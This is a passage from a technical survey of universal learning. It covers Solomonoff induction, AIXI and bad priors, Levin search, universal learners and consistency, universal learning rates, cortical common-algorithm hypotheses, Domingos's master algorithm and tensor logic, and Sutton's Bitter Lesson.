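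The bad cases come from rare openings. Suppose the mixture gives an opening a probability of one in a billion, and a predictor copies the mixture except after that opening, where it assigns a probability of one half to each of the next 10 million symbols. This adds at most 0.01 bits to its average loss. But if a source always produces this opening and then follows a fixed pattern, the predictor will have learned nothing about the pattern 10 million symbols later. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models can have excellent average scores and still do badly on rare tasks. They propose giving an important but rare family of tasks a larger share of the training data, since the bound for that family depends on its share.

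### The choice of reference machine

As with Kolmogorov complexity, switching to another programming language, or reference machine, changes the mixture's total loss by at most about the length of a translator between the two. For a 1,000-bit translator, that is 0.001 bits per symbol over a million symbols, but over a few hundred symbols the choice of machine can determine every prediction. Sterkenburg notes that, for any particular sequence, two machines can differ by as much as you like in the probability they give it.

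Defenders of Solomonoff induction often respond to concerns about the choice of machine by saying that different machines lead to the same predictions in the long run. Sterkenburg reports a dilemma that Sven Neth posed in 2023. The predictions of the exact mixture do converge, but nobody can compute it, and computable approximations based on different machines need not converge, even on computable data. Defenders therefore can't use approximation to address incomputability and also use convergence to address the choice of machine.

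Ebtekar and colleagues answer that if a better machine is available to us, the store should include a program that imitates it. The mixture can then run that program with a short command. This works well for ordinary programming languages, because a computer with web access can install Python in one line, whatever language it started with.

The theorem does not deal with a rigged reference machine, because it uses that machine to measure the extra information in a rival's code. On a machine that needs 5,000 bits to open Python but only five to run a program that predicts nonsense, a ten-line Python script could count as containing thousands of bits of extra information about the data. The script could then predict much better than the mixture without contradicting the theorem. We can avoid this by choosing a sensible machine, but as Sterkenburg says, arguments for a particular machine look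 like arguments for a particular inductive bias. That bias does little harm for long data and the languages people actually use, but the problem remains in principle.

The choice of machine matters more when the predictor is approximate. If a c-bit translator can convert programs between two machines in either direction, the exact mixture loses only about c bits by using the wrong machine. For an approximate predictor, Li and Teng's bound on the average extra error includes a term of about 4ᶜ × η, which is about a million times η for a 10-bit translator.

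### From prediction to action

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff induction to reinforcement learning with an idealised agent called AIXI. AIXI's mixture covers all computable environments instead of sequences. An environment here is a program that takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected total of discounted future rewards under this mixture, given everything that has happened so far.

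Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a bad reference machine can do permanent damage in this setting. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is its expected future reward on the same scale. They start with any computable policy, however foolish, and define a "trap" environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows this policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. They then form a new mixture that gives the trap a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number.

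While the agent follows the policy, the trap and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so no evidence changes their relative weights. The trap keeps a probability of 1/(1 + ε), or about 99 per cent when ε = 0.01. A deviation earns nothing in the trap and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is below 0.01. AIXI therefore follows the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than 0.01, even if another action would actually earn 1 for ever. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture itself.

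A predictor recovers from the same kind of mistake because each new symbol tests all the experts, regardless of what the predictor guessed. An agent, however, gets evidence only about the actions it takes. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own policy, but it may never find out what other actions would have led to.

AIXI can fail at even simple prediction tasks when its predictions count as actions. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI keep to a policy that gets only every third bit right, which earns 1/3 per bit on average, although random guessing would earn 1/2. This can't happen if the agent cares only about the next reward, because the prior works by making AIXI expect low later rewards if it deviates from the policy.

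Bad priors also undermine Shane Legg and Hutter's proposed measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI built with one prior can score close to the minimum under another. For a suitable prior, doing nothing scores close to the maximum. They also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some. Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is optimal in this sense, but this property does not distinguish it from any other policy.

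Requiring short translators to and from an ordinary machine is not enough to rule out strange machines, because a dogmatic machine can meet that requirement. With ε = 0.01, one of its translators needs only 7 bits. The length of the other depends mainly on the ordinary machine and the policy, and a policy such as "do nothing" is very short. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to define a natural machine by how easily machines simulate one another, but the probability distribution he was looking for does not exist.

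Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds extra exploration to AIXI, and its average shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero whatever the reference machine. But the best achievable value depends on the agent's present situation, so an agent caught in an inescapable trap meets this standard because it can do no better. BayesExp must also take exploratory actions that it calculates are very likely to be damaging or dangerous.

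### Networks trained on random programs

A neural network can be trained to imitate Solomonoff induction without anyone calculating the mixture. Running randomly chosen programs produces sequences with exactly the mixture's probabilities. A predictor has the lowest average logarithmic loss when it gives the true probabilities, so a large enough network, trained well enough on enough of these sequences, should move towards the mixture.

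Grau-Moya and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tried this with transformers and several kinds of recurrent network, which read a sequence while updating an internal memory. They generated random programs in a minimal language with seven instructions, ran each for at most 1,000 steps, and kept up to 256 symbols of output. Each network trained on about 64 million sequences. Larger networks did better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. The researchers had no exact mixture to compare the networks with, so they calculated an upper limit on the mixture's loss from shortened versions of the programs that had produced the data. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit, though the limit is loose.

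A separate experiment compared the networks with a known optimal predictor, using sequences from random sources in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. The largest transformer matched the optimal predictor on sequences of 256 symbols. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers failed, and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, did best. Failing on longer sequences is a serious shortcoming in an imitation of Solomonoff induction, whose guarantees hold for data of any length.

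Transformers trained on the random programs also became slightly more accurate on fifteen other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues say that they can't guarantee their networks are universal and that random programs rarely resemble tasks people care about. One remedy is to sample some programs more often than others. They prove that the mixture remains universal under mild conditions, as long as every program keeps a positive probability. In their programming language, a better choice of probabilities increased the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137.

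*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network, the generator, to write the programs whose output the learner trains on. The generator's reward depends on whether a program's output would push the learner further in the direction training has recently been changing it. Rewarding output that is hard to predict would have encouraged the generator to insert random bytes. Both networks start from random weights, and neither trains on natural data, although the researchers used web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate.

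The learner's predictions of real text, images, speech and music improved steadily with more computing power. They improved much more slowly when the researchers sampled programs from a fixed prior that favoured short ones. The generator produced a program for the Fibonacci numbers by round 512, whereas 164 million programs from the fixed prior included none. The self-play learner could also learn tasks such as reversing a string from examples in its prompt, with almost perfect accuracy, while the learner trained on the fixed prior showed little sign of this ability.

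Both methods draw on the same space of programs, so universality cannot explain the difference. The gain came from changing which programs appeared most often in training, which supports Sterkenburg's emphasis on the choice of inductive bias. The network's bias toward simple functions probably matters too. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that even training data drawn from Solomonoff's mixture do not determine a network's behaviour on unseen inputs.

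Cowsik and colleagues also trained networks on sequences from random grammars, a more specialised source of data with nested structure like that of sentences. These networks predicted text and code better than the self-play learner, but were substantially worse on images, music and speech. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is unknown whether the same pattern would hold at the size of current language models.

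## Universal learning algorithms that can be computed

No computer can run Solomonoff's mixture exactly, but some computable algorithms also have guarantees for every computable problem. Most of them derive from a search method that Leonid Levin published in 1973. Their guarantees hold only up to a constant factor, or only after enough data, so their usefulness depends on the size of that factor or the amount of data required.

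### Levin's universal search

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Levin's search applies to any problem of this kind. It runs every possible program on the problem in parallel, checks each answer as it appears, and stops at the first correct one.

Infinitely many programs can't all have an equal share of the computer's time. A program of ℓ bits gets a share of 2^(−ℓ), the same number that Solomonoff induction uses as its weight. If a program needs t seconds to solve the problem and check the answer, the whole search takes at most

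2^ℓ × t

seconds, as Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, explains. This holds for every program that solves the problem, including the fastest, even if nobody has discovered it. The factor 2^ℓ also stays the same as the problems get bigger. If some unknown program can factor numbers of d digits in a time proportional to d³, then so can Levin's search.

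For a program that takes one second to run, the limit is 34 years if the program is 30 bits long and about 35,000 years if it is 40 bits long. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin (2022) acknowledges that this notion of an optimal algorithm "ignores constant factors completely".

### Searching for a learning algorithm

A learner can't be certain that its rule is right, because the labels of future cases are unknown. But it can test the rule on labelled examples, and a rule that passes a long enough test is probably a good one. Goldreich and Ron (1997), in *A Universal Learning Algorithm*, combined such tests with Levin's method to build an algorithm that runs all learning algorithms in parallel and evaluates the results. For any class of rules that some algorithm can learn, it takes at most a constant factor longer than the best algorithm for that class.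 "Learn" here means "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, in which the user chooses two small numbers, ε and δ, and the learner returns a rule with an error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

In the journal version of the paper, Goldreich and Ron also claimed that the algorithm was optimal in time and data use simultaneously. They posted a correction in October 2008. David Soloveichik had shown that no such result is possible, and they found that their proof covered only time.

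Soloveichik (2008), in *Statistical Learning of Arbitrary Computable Classifiers*, considers every computable way of labelling strings of binary digits with yes or no. No fixed number of examples is enough for all of them, so the learner decides for itself when to stop asking for more. Soloveichik first proves that a computable learner can succeed on all these labellings. The learner numbers all possible programs and requires program number i to label

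m(i) = [2 ln i + ln(1/δ) + ln(π²/6)] / ε

examples correctly, rounded up. It runs these tests in parallel and returns the first program that passes. With ε and δ both at 0.05, program 1 must get 70 examples right, program one million must get 623 right, and program one billion must get 899 right. The tests become stricter fast enough that the chance of any bad program passing, out of the whole infinite list, is below δ.

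Soloveichik's second result shows that these numbers give a misleadingly low impression of how much data is needed. For every computable learner of this universal kind, there is a computable labelling for which the number of examples the learner may need has no limit. For any number m, some source of inputs will make the learner use more than m examples, with a probability that can be as high as 80 per cent when ε and δ are 0.05. The labelling stays the same, and only the frequency of the different inputs changes. A learner designed for this labelling alone could return it without any data, so a universal learner can't always keep its use of data within a constant factor of the best learner's.

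The learner wastes examples because it can't determine which programs will finish. Suppose program 1,000 always gives the right label but takes a week. It needs to pass only 347 tests, but the learner can't distinguish a slow program from one that will run forever. It therefore can't simply wait, and starts testing later programs, which require more examples. If a device could identify the programs that finish, the learner could test only those, in order, and never need more than 347 examples. Such a device is impossible because it would solve the halting problem. Soloveichik concludes that the waste is entirely due to the requirement that the learner be computable.

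To prove this, Soloveichik divides the strings into batches, with batches for every value of m, and defines a program that labels them. To label a string, the program finds its batch, simulates the learner on every possible labelling of that batch, and uses the labelling most likely to make the learner request more than m examples. This procedure is computable because the learner is. The resulting single labelling works against the learner for every value of m, whereas the adversary in the no-free-lunch theorem needed a new problem for each number of examples.

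### Nakkiran's universal learner

Nakkiran (2021), in *Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws*, describes a universal learner that is simple enough to write out in full. The user provides n examples and a time limit, such as n² steps. The learner then does the following:

1. List the first log n programs, starting with the shortest.
2. Run each program on 99 per cent of the examples, stopping it at the time limit, and keep the predictor it returns, if any.
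3. Measure each predictor's error rate on the other 1 per cent.
4. Return the predictor with the lowest error rate.

This resembles the earlier program that chose among a thousand learners, except that its menu grows with the data until it has included every program. On average over training sets, its error is at most

the lowest average error of any program on the menu, given 0.99n examples, + 10√2 × √[(log log n + log 2) / n].

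With a million examples and natural logarithms, the menu has 13 programs and the last term is about 2.6 percentage points. As n grows, this term shrinks towards zero and the menu gets longer. If some program within the time limit has an error that falls in proportion to n^(−α), with α below 1/2, the universal learner's error eventually falls at the same rate. The learner's running time exceeds the limit by a small factor that grows with the logarithm of n. Nakkiran points out that the menu must eventually include a program that starts from the exact weights of GPT-3 and trains them further on the user's examples, as well as any method that researchers will invent by 2035.

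However, the learner tries program number k only when the number of examples, n, exceeds eᵏ. Consider a 30-bit program, which is shorter than four letters of ordinary text. About a billion programs are shorter than 30 bits, so k is at least 2³⁰, or 1.07 billion. The learner would therefore need more than e^(1.07 billion) examples to try it, and that number has about 466 million digits. With 10⁸⁰ examples, roughly one for every atom in the observable universe, the learner would try 184 programs, none of them longer than seven bits.

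Statistics alone requires far less data than this. By Soloveichik's formula, about 900 examples are enough to test the billionth program when the labels contain no noise. Nakkiran keeps the list of candidate programs short to limit the running time. A user could start with a billion programs on the list, but running each for an hour would take one computer about 114,000 years. Searching blindly for long programs therefore requires either an impossible amount of data or an impractical amount of time.

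Nakkiran gives two reasons why this learner doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems. First, the guarantee doesn't set one value of n by which the learner must do well on every problem, so at any n it still does badly on some, such as those that require a program it doesn't yet consider. Second, the guarantee compares the learner only with computable learning algorithms, each of which has a fixed place on the list, and not with every possible rule.

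### Success in the limit

Some much simpler methods approach the lowest possible error on every problem as the training data grow, if the examples are independent draws from a fixed source. This property is called universal consistency, and Stone (1977), in *Consistent Nonparametric Regression*, first proved that such methods can have it. One of them, the k-nearest-neighbours method, labels a new case by majority vote among the k training examples most similar to it. For the method to be universally consistent when inputs are lists of numbers, k must grow without limit as the data accumulate, while its share of the training examples shrinks towards zero. Setting k to the square root of the number of examples meets both conditions, giving 100 neighbours for 10,000 examples and 1,000 for a million.

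To see why k must grow, suppose that 70 per cent of the labels in some neighbourhood are yes. The best possible rule predicts yes there and is wrong 30 per cent of the time. If k stays at 1, the nearest neighbour's label differs from the new one 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 per cent of the time, however much data there is. A majority vote among many neighbours will almost always be yes. But those neighbours must also be close to the new point, so k can't grow as fast as n.

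Universal consistency does not guarantee any rate of convergence. In *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, Devroye (1982) shows that for any learner and any sequence of positive numbers that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a problem on which the learner's error exceeds the lowest possible error by more than that sequence for infinitely many sample sizes n. The sequence 1/ln n, for example, is 7.2 percentage points at a million examples and still 3.6 points at a trillion. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) note that this problem stays the same for every n, whereas in some other results the adversary can choose a different problem for each n.

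We can guarantee a rate of learning only if we know something about the correct rule. In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) assume that the rule belongs to a known class and that the labels contain no noise. They prove that, for all but a few trivial classes, the best learner's error falls either exponentially, in proportion to 1/n, or arbitrarily slowly, where n is the number of training examples.

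The exponential rate is easiest to see with a finite class. Suppose there are 1,000 rules and every wrong one errs on at least 5 per cent of cases. The chance that some wrong rule fits all n examples is at most 1,000 × 0.95ⁿ. This bound is 3.5 per cent for 200 examples and about one in a million for 400. At a rate of 1/n, doubling the data would only halve the error.

For infinite classes, the rate depends on whether an opponent can keep a game against the learner going forever. In each round, the opponent names an input, the learner guesses its label, and the opponent declares the guess wrong. At least one rule in the class must always fit all the answers so far. Suppose each rule labels numbers "yes" at or above some cutoff and "no" below it. If the cutoff can be any real number, the opponent can continue forever, because there is always another number between any two. If the cutoff must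 be a positive whole number, the learner can first guess "no". The opponent must then answer "yes", say at 1,000, which leaves only a thousand possible cutoffs, so the game must end.

The error can fall exponentially if and only if the opponent can't continue for ever. Arbitrarily slow learning is unavoidable when the opponent can also win a harder game, in which it names one input, then two together, then three, and so on, choosing the labels freely in each round. Hanneke and Moran (2026) show in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* that the same games determine the rates when labels are noisy or no rule in the class is exactly right. The rates then describe how quickly the learner's error approaches the lowest error of any rule in the class.

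| Class of rules | Rate without noise | Rate with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Any finite class with at least three rules | Exponential | Exponential |
| Cutoffs at whole numbers | Exponential | Just short of exponential |
| Cutoffs anywhere on a line | 1/n | Slightly faster than 1/√n |
| All possible rules on a line | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow |

Each rate includes constants that depend on the problem, so even exponential learning can take arbitrarily long to start. Bousquet and colleagues give an example that can be described with numbered boxes, where box k holds k inputs. Each rule labels the inputs in one box yes or no in any pattern, and labels all other inputs no. The learner predicts no until it sees its first yes. That example reveals the box and leaves only finitely many possible rules, so the error falls exponentially from then on. But for any fixed number of examples, some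 box is too large to learn from that many. This class has infinite VC dimension, so it is unlearnable under the classical theory.

### Learning whenever learning is possible

Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, drops the assumption that examples are independent draws from one source. Anyone trying to learn already assumes that learning is possible, so Hanneke looks for a learner that needs no other assumption. It must succeed on every stream of inputs for which some learner could learn all possible rules.

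On some streams this is impossible. If the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and so on, each occurring once, and the labels can follow any rule, the labels seen so far give no information about later ones. Hanneke proves that learning from a fixed set of labelled examples is possible exactly when the inputs don't keep moving into new regions in this way. More precisely, for any series of regions, each inside the one before and with no point common to all of them, the long-run share of inputs falling in each region must shrink to zero along the series. In the counting example, the numbers above 10, above 100, above 1,000 and so on form such a series, but each region contains all but finitely many of the inputs, so the share stays at 100 per cent.

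Whether one learner can succeed on all the possible streams depends on whether it can keep adjusting after training. For inputs such as points on a line, no such learner exists if it must keep the predictor it had at the end of training. Hanneke constructs a learner that succeeds by adjusting as it sees new inputs, even without their labels. Few methods in common use do this.

Hanneke left open the case in which the learner finds out the right label after every prediction. *Universal Online Learning* (2022) solves it with a variant of the nearest-neighbour method. The learner copies the label of the nearest example, but deletes each example after using it a set number of times. Ordinary nearest-neighbour methods do not work in this case. Both results assume a limit on how bad a single mistake can be.

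Hanneke also proves that no statistical test can reliably determine from the data whether learning is possible on a given stream. The learner therefore has to assume, without a reliable check, that learning is possible, much as Hume's argument would lead us to expect. It needs no other assumption about the inputs.

Bousquet and colleagues and Hanneke define learners as mathematical functions that a program may not be able to compute. In *Computable universal online learning*, Kalociński and Steifer (2025) study a setting where an opponent reveals labels one at a time, always leaving some rule in the class that fits, and the learner must make only finitely many mistakes. They construct a class of computable rules that a program can list but only an uncomputable learner can learn.

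The difficulty is that the opponent doesn't have to commit to one rule. For example, if every rule in the class assigns "yes" to exactly one number, the opponent can still answer "no" forever, although no rule does so. In the class that Kalociński and Steifer construct, the opponent can likewise follow a labelling that no program can compute. When a program can list the class and some learner has a fixed limit on its mistakes, there is always a computable learner that also has a fixed limit. As in Soloveichik's result, requiring the learner to be computable makes learning harder when there is no fixed limit.

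### Neural networks that emulate other learners

A neural network with carefully chosen initial weights can also be a universal learner of a kind. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove this for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a standard training method that repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a few examples at a time. They call a learner efficient if its running time and data grow no faster than some fixed power of the input size. For any problem that an efficient learner can solve from examples, SGD can train some network of reasonable size to almost the same accuracy.

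Abbe and Sandon choose the initial weights so that the network works as a computer running the other learner. Some parts of the network carry out that learner's calculations, and SGD leaves them unchanged. Other parts serve as memory, and SGD writes the required values into them. SGD makes no adjustment when the network already predicts an example correctly, so the memory would miss some of the data if Abbe and Sandon did not attach random bits to each input.

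The initial weights don't depend on the rule the network has to learn. If the user sets a limit on time and data, one set of initial weights can work for every problem that some learner can solve within that limit.

The construction needs very small batches, and the proof uses one example at a time. Abbe and Sandon use parity problems to show why small batches are needed. The input is a list of n yes/no entries, and the label records whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd number of yeses. An efficient learner can find the subset by solving a set of equations, so their network can learn parity problems too.

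Full gradient descent, which averages over all possible examples before each adjustment, fails to learn parity rules if even a tiny amount of noise affects the weights. Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the average contains almost no information about which rule is right, and the noise hides what little there is. For large n, a network of reasonable size trained this way does negligibly better than guessing, even after nearly 2^(n/10) steps.

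SGD can fail on parities too when the initial weights and each adjustment are somewhat noisier. Ordinary networks start from random weights, so the positive theorem doesn't cover them. The theorem shows that no general barrier prevents SGD from learning what other efficient methods can learn. But in the theorem's network, the learning strategy comes from the initial weights, and SGD only carries it out. Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to use such a network instead of the learner it imitates.

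### Constants and sample sizes

Reducing one constant in a universal algorithm can make another much worse. Hutter found a way to avoid the factor of 2^ℓ in Levin's search. This algorithm looks for mathematical proofs that a program solves the problem within some time limit, and concentrates on the fastest program for which it has found one. It is at most about five times slower than the best program with such a proof, apart from the time needed to calculate the time limit and a fixed extra cost. The bound on that fixed cost is roughly

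40 × 2^(L+1) × L²

steps, where L is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, which is about 125 characters of text, this exceeds 10³⁰⁰. The cost doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so it becomes negligible for large enough problems, but nobody will ever have a problem that large.

A better choice of programming language can shrink these constants. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) describes a system that learns from experience to give short codes to the kinds of programs that tend to be useful. If this reduces the code for a one-second program from 40 bits to 15, the limit on Levin's search time falls from 35,000 years to about nine hours. Yet a universal search that starts with the worse codes could eventually find and run the better system, so the two differ only by a constant factor and are equally good by the standard of Levin's theorem.

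Levin thinks people must have efficient and fairly universal methods of guessing built in, since they solve such problems far faster than a blind search would. Nakkiran asks how researchers should measure progress in algorithm design if the best long-run rates are so easy to obtain. They can compare how much data and computing time each algorithm needs on the problems people actually have, amounts that these theorems leave almost entirely open.

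## Proposals for a single general-purpose learner

Levin supposes that people have efficient and fairly universal methods of guessing built in. If so, the obvious place to look for them is the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. Different regions of the cortex handle sight, hearing, movement and planning, but some neuroscientists and engineers think every region runs the same learning algorithm. Other researchers hope to build a general-purpose learner by merging existing methods, relying on computing power, or having machines learn from their own trial and error.

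### One algorithm in the cortex

In the 1950s the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle found that cells stacked vertically in a cat's cortex respond to similar stimuli, and called these stacks columns. Almost all regions of the cortex also share the same six layers, as *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif of local field potential power* notes. In 1978 Mountcastle proposed that columns throughout the cortex process information in a qualitatively similar way, so there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory cortex". On this view, the visual cortex handles vision because its signals come from the eyes.

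The phrase "common algorithm" comes from the engineer Jeff Hawkins, who used it in 2004 to describe Mountcastle's conclusion. Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* points out that Mountcastle claimed only a similar processing function. In a later review, *The columnar organization of the neocortex* (1997), Mountcastle allowed that columns in different large regions may vary in their cells, their connections and how they process signals.

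The best-known evidence for a common algorithm comes from experiments on newborn ferrets. Mriganka Sur's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology removed the nerves that carry sound to the auditory thalamus, which relays signals to the auditory cortex. Nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the auditory thalamus, which then passed visual signals to the auditory cortex.

In a normal visual cortex, each cell responds best to edges at a particular angle, and neighbouring cells usually prefer similar angles. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found the same arrangement in the auditory cortex of adult rewired ferrets. The cells were as selective as those in a normal visual cortex, but their map was less orderly. It had 1.1 pinwheels (points around which cells preferring all the angles meet) per square millimetre, compared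 with 4.5 in the visual cortex. The long-range connections between cells were patchier than in a normal auditory cortex, but less patchy than in a visual one.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, describe a companion experiment in which rewired ferrets learned to respond differently to lights and sounds. The animals still recognised lights as lights when they had to rely mainly on the rewired pathway. After the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets lost most of their ability to detect lights on that side but could still detect sounds. The rewired pathway also let them tell coarse stripes from finer ones, though less sharply than normal vision.

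These results show that the signals a region receives early in life strongly affect what it learns to do. They are weaker evidence that any region could learn anything. Makin and Krakauer argue that the auditory and visual cortex already share a basic design, so the ferrets' auditory cortex may have applied its usual operations to a new input. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *Frequently Asked Questions for The Atoms of Neural Computation*, add that researchers had demonstrated such rewiring only between primary sensory regions, which are most likely to be alike. They knew of no successful attempt to send visual signals to the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning.

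Makin and Krakauer report that most babies who have a stroke around the time of birth have lifelong disabilities. If cortical regions were interchangeable, these babies should recover well, because healthy regions could take over the work of damaged ones. Some children with damage to the left side of the brain, which usually dominates in language, still develop normal language, but they rely on the matching areas on the right side, which also contribute to language in healthy people.

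Regions of the cortex also differ physically. According to Marcus and colleagues, the main excitatory cells in the prefrontal cortex have up to 23 times as many spines, the small outgrowths that receive signals, as those in the primary visual cortex. The mix of inhibitory cells also differs. Marcus and colleagues suggest that the cortex contains many kinds of circuit, perhaps including some for recognising patterns, some for holding items in memory and some for putting actions in order. They call their list of circuits a preliminary guess.

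Even the column may not be a standard unit. Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, note that columns lack clear anatomical boundaries, that many regions aren't organised in columns, and that columns vary between and within species. Rats and squirrels have cells that are highly selective for the angle of an edge, but these cells aren't arranged in columns. Some researchers now look instead for a "canonical microcircuit", a standard pattern of connections between cell types. It isn't yet known whether all mammals share one.

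A common learning algorithm is still possible, because one training procedure can run on networks with different wiring. The ferret results fit that idea quite well, because the input shaped what individual cells responded to, while the region's original wiring may have limited how orderly the map became. But wiring is a source of inductive bias, and evolution seems to have set it differently in different regions. If so, the cortex would be a family of related learners and would not meet the standard of practical breadth, which requires the same settings for every task.

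### Domingos's master algorithm

Pedro Domingos proposed building a universal learner from methods that already work. His 2015 book *The Master Algorithm* divides machine learning into five schools, which Collins (2017) describes in a review, *Pedro Domingos's The Master Algorithm*.

| School | Core method | How it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolists | Inverse deduction | Finds rules that would make known facts follow from one another |
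| Connectionists | Backpropagation | Adjusts the connections in a network to reduce its errors |
| Evolutionaries | Genetic algorithms | Keeps the best candidates, then mutates and recombines them |
| Bayesians | Bayes' rule | Updates the probability of each hypothesis as evidence arrives |
| Analogisers | Nearest neighbours and support vector machines | Treats a new case like the old cases it most resembles |

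Domingos argued that each school had solved a problem the others had not, so a learner that combined their methods could handle all of them. The proposed common language was Markov logic, which attaches a weight to each logical rule. The probability of a possible state of the world x is proportional to

exp(Σ wᵢnᵢ(x)),

where wᵢ is the weight of rule i and nᵢ(x) is the number of cases in which the rule holds. Suppose the rule "colleagues speak the same language" has a weight of 2. Each pair of colleagues who break it makes a state e², or about 7.4, times less probable, whereas in ordinary logic a single exception would make the state impossible. In Domingos's plan, genetic search would find the rules, gradient descent would set their weights, and the learner would prefer the rules that were most probable given the data.

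Turning these scores into probabilities takes a lot of calculation, because the learner has to add them up over all possible states. For 1,000 people, there are a million statements of the form "A considers B a colleague", and each can be true or false, so there are 2^1,000,000 states. Approximations help, but Domingos (2025), in *Tensor Logic*, acknowledges that the amount of computation inference requires has held Markov logic back.

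In KDnuggets' *5 Tribes of Machine Learning*, Domingos also answers the objection that the no-free-lunch theorems make a master algorithm impossible. Domingos replies that the algorithm only has to work in our world, and that it takes knowledge as an input as well as data. The first reply is sound, for the reasons Goldblum and colleagues give. The second makes the claim easier to defend but weaker, since whoever supplies the knowledge supplies part of the inductive bias. Domingos adds that what the algorithm learns depends on the data and the evaluation function it is given. So even a perfect master algorithm would not by itself determine whether the resulting behaviour was correct.

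Tensor logic, Domingos's more recent proposal, is a programming language in which logical rules and neural networks take the same form. A tensor is a table of numbers with any number of dimensions. Take the rule that you can get from x to z with one change if there is a train from x to some station y and a train from y to z. Let T be a table in which T(x, y) is 1 if there is a train from x to y and 0 if there isn't. The rule then becomes

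C(x, z) = step(Σ_y T(x, y) T(y, z)).

The sum counts the stations where you could change, and the step function turns any positive count into 1. A layer of a neural network also multiplies tables, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the result. If the entries can be any numbers and a smooth curve replaces the step, gradient descent can learn the entries from data.

Domingos also describes a "temperature" setting for reasoning about objects represented as lists of numbers. At zero, the system draws only conclusions that follow from its rules. At higher temperatures, it also applies information about one object to similar objects. Domingos says that a low temperature makes the system immune to hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. That immunity covers only errors of reasoning, because a system that has learned a false rule will still draw false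 conclusions from it.

*Implementing Tensor Logic* (2026) confirms that the logical and numerical versions of a rule give identical results on a test problem. It also uses tensor logic to fill in missing facts in FB15k-237, a standard collection of facts about people, places and films. Tensor logic scored 0.307, and 0.335 on questions that required combining several facts. The score is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank given to the right answer, so a perfect score is 1. Matching the best existing methods was not a goal of the paper, which tests only a simple kind of logic.

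Domingos shows how to write neural networks, logic programs, kernel machines and probabilistic models in tensor logic, which covers four of the five schools. But a language that can express every learner is universal only in the sense of representation, the weakest of the five meanings of the word. The user must still choose the equations and the loss function, and these choices introduce much of the bias.

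### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton thinks researchers should put much less effort into such choices. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computing power have beaten methods built on human knowledge. He calls the lesson bitter because researchers had usually spent years building that knowledge into their systems.

Sutton's examples come from four fields. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models won a competition in the 1970s against programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later beat those models with even less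 built-in knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks replaced methods that looked for edges and other features chosen by people.

Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper. Suppose expert knowledge improves a program as much as ten times the computing power would. If the computing power available for a given price doubles every two years, a program without that knowledge will match the expert program's original performance in less than seven years. However, the expert program can use cheaper computing too, and it would stay ahead for ever if its knowledge were always worth a factor of ten.

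The lesson therefore also depends on the claim that built-in knowledge gets in the way as computing power grows. Sutton says that such knowledge tends to complicate methods so that they make less use of extra computing, and that time spent on it is time not spent on general methods. Both tendencies seem plausible, but neither has to hold in every case. Even the chess program judged positions partly with knowledge that its designers had obtained from grandmasters.

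Sutton's essay is about which inductive biases remain useful as computing power grows. People sometimes read it as saying that a learner needs no such biases, which would contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, but Sutton does not say this. He notes that modern vision networks still use convolution and certain invariances, which keep the answer the same when an image changes in unimportant ways. He recommends building in "meta-methods" that can discover the structure of the world, and these have biases of their own. He objects to building in the discoveries themselves, such as particular ideas about space or objects.

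Sutton's argument is also a generalisation from past cases, and DeLong (2025), in *Richard S. Sutton*, asks how far it extends. That may depend on the supply of data, which was plentiful in Sutton's examples. A program can play as many games of chess or Go as its computer allows, and there are many recordings and photographs to learn from. But more computing power can't produce more patients with a rare disease, so doctors' knowledge of such diseases may remain valuable for much longer.

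### Learning from experience

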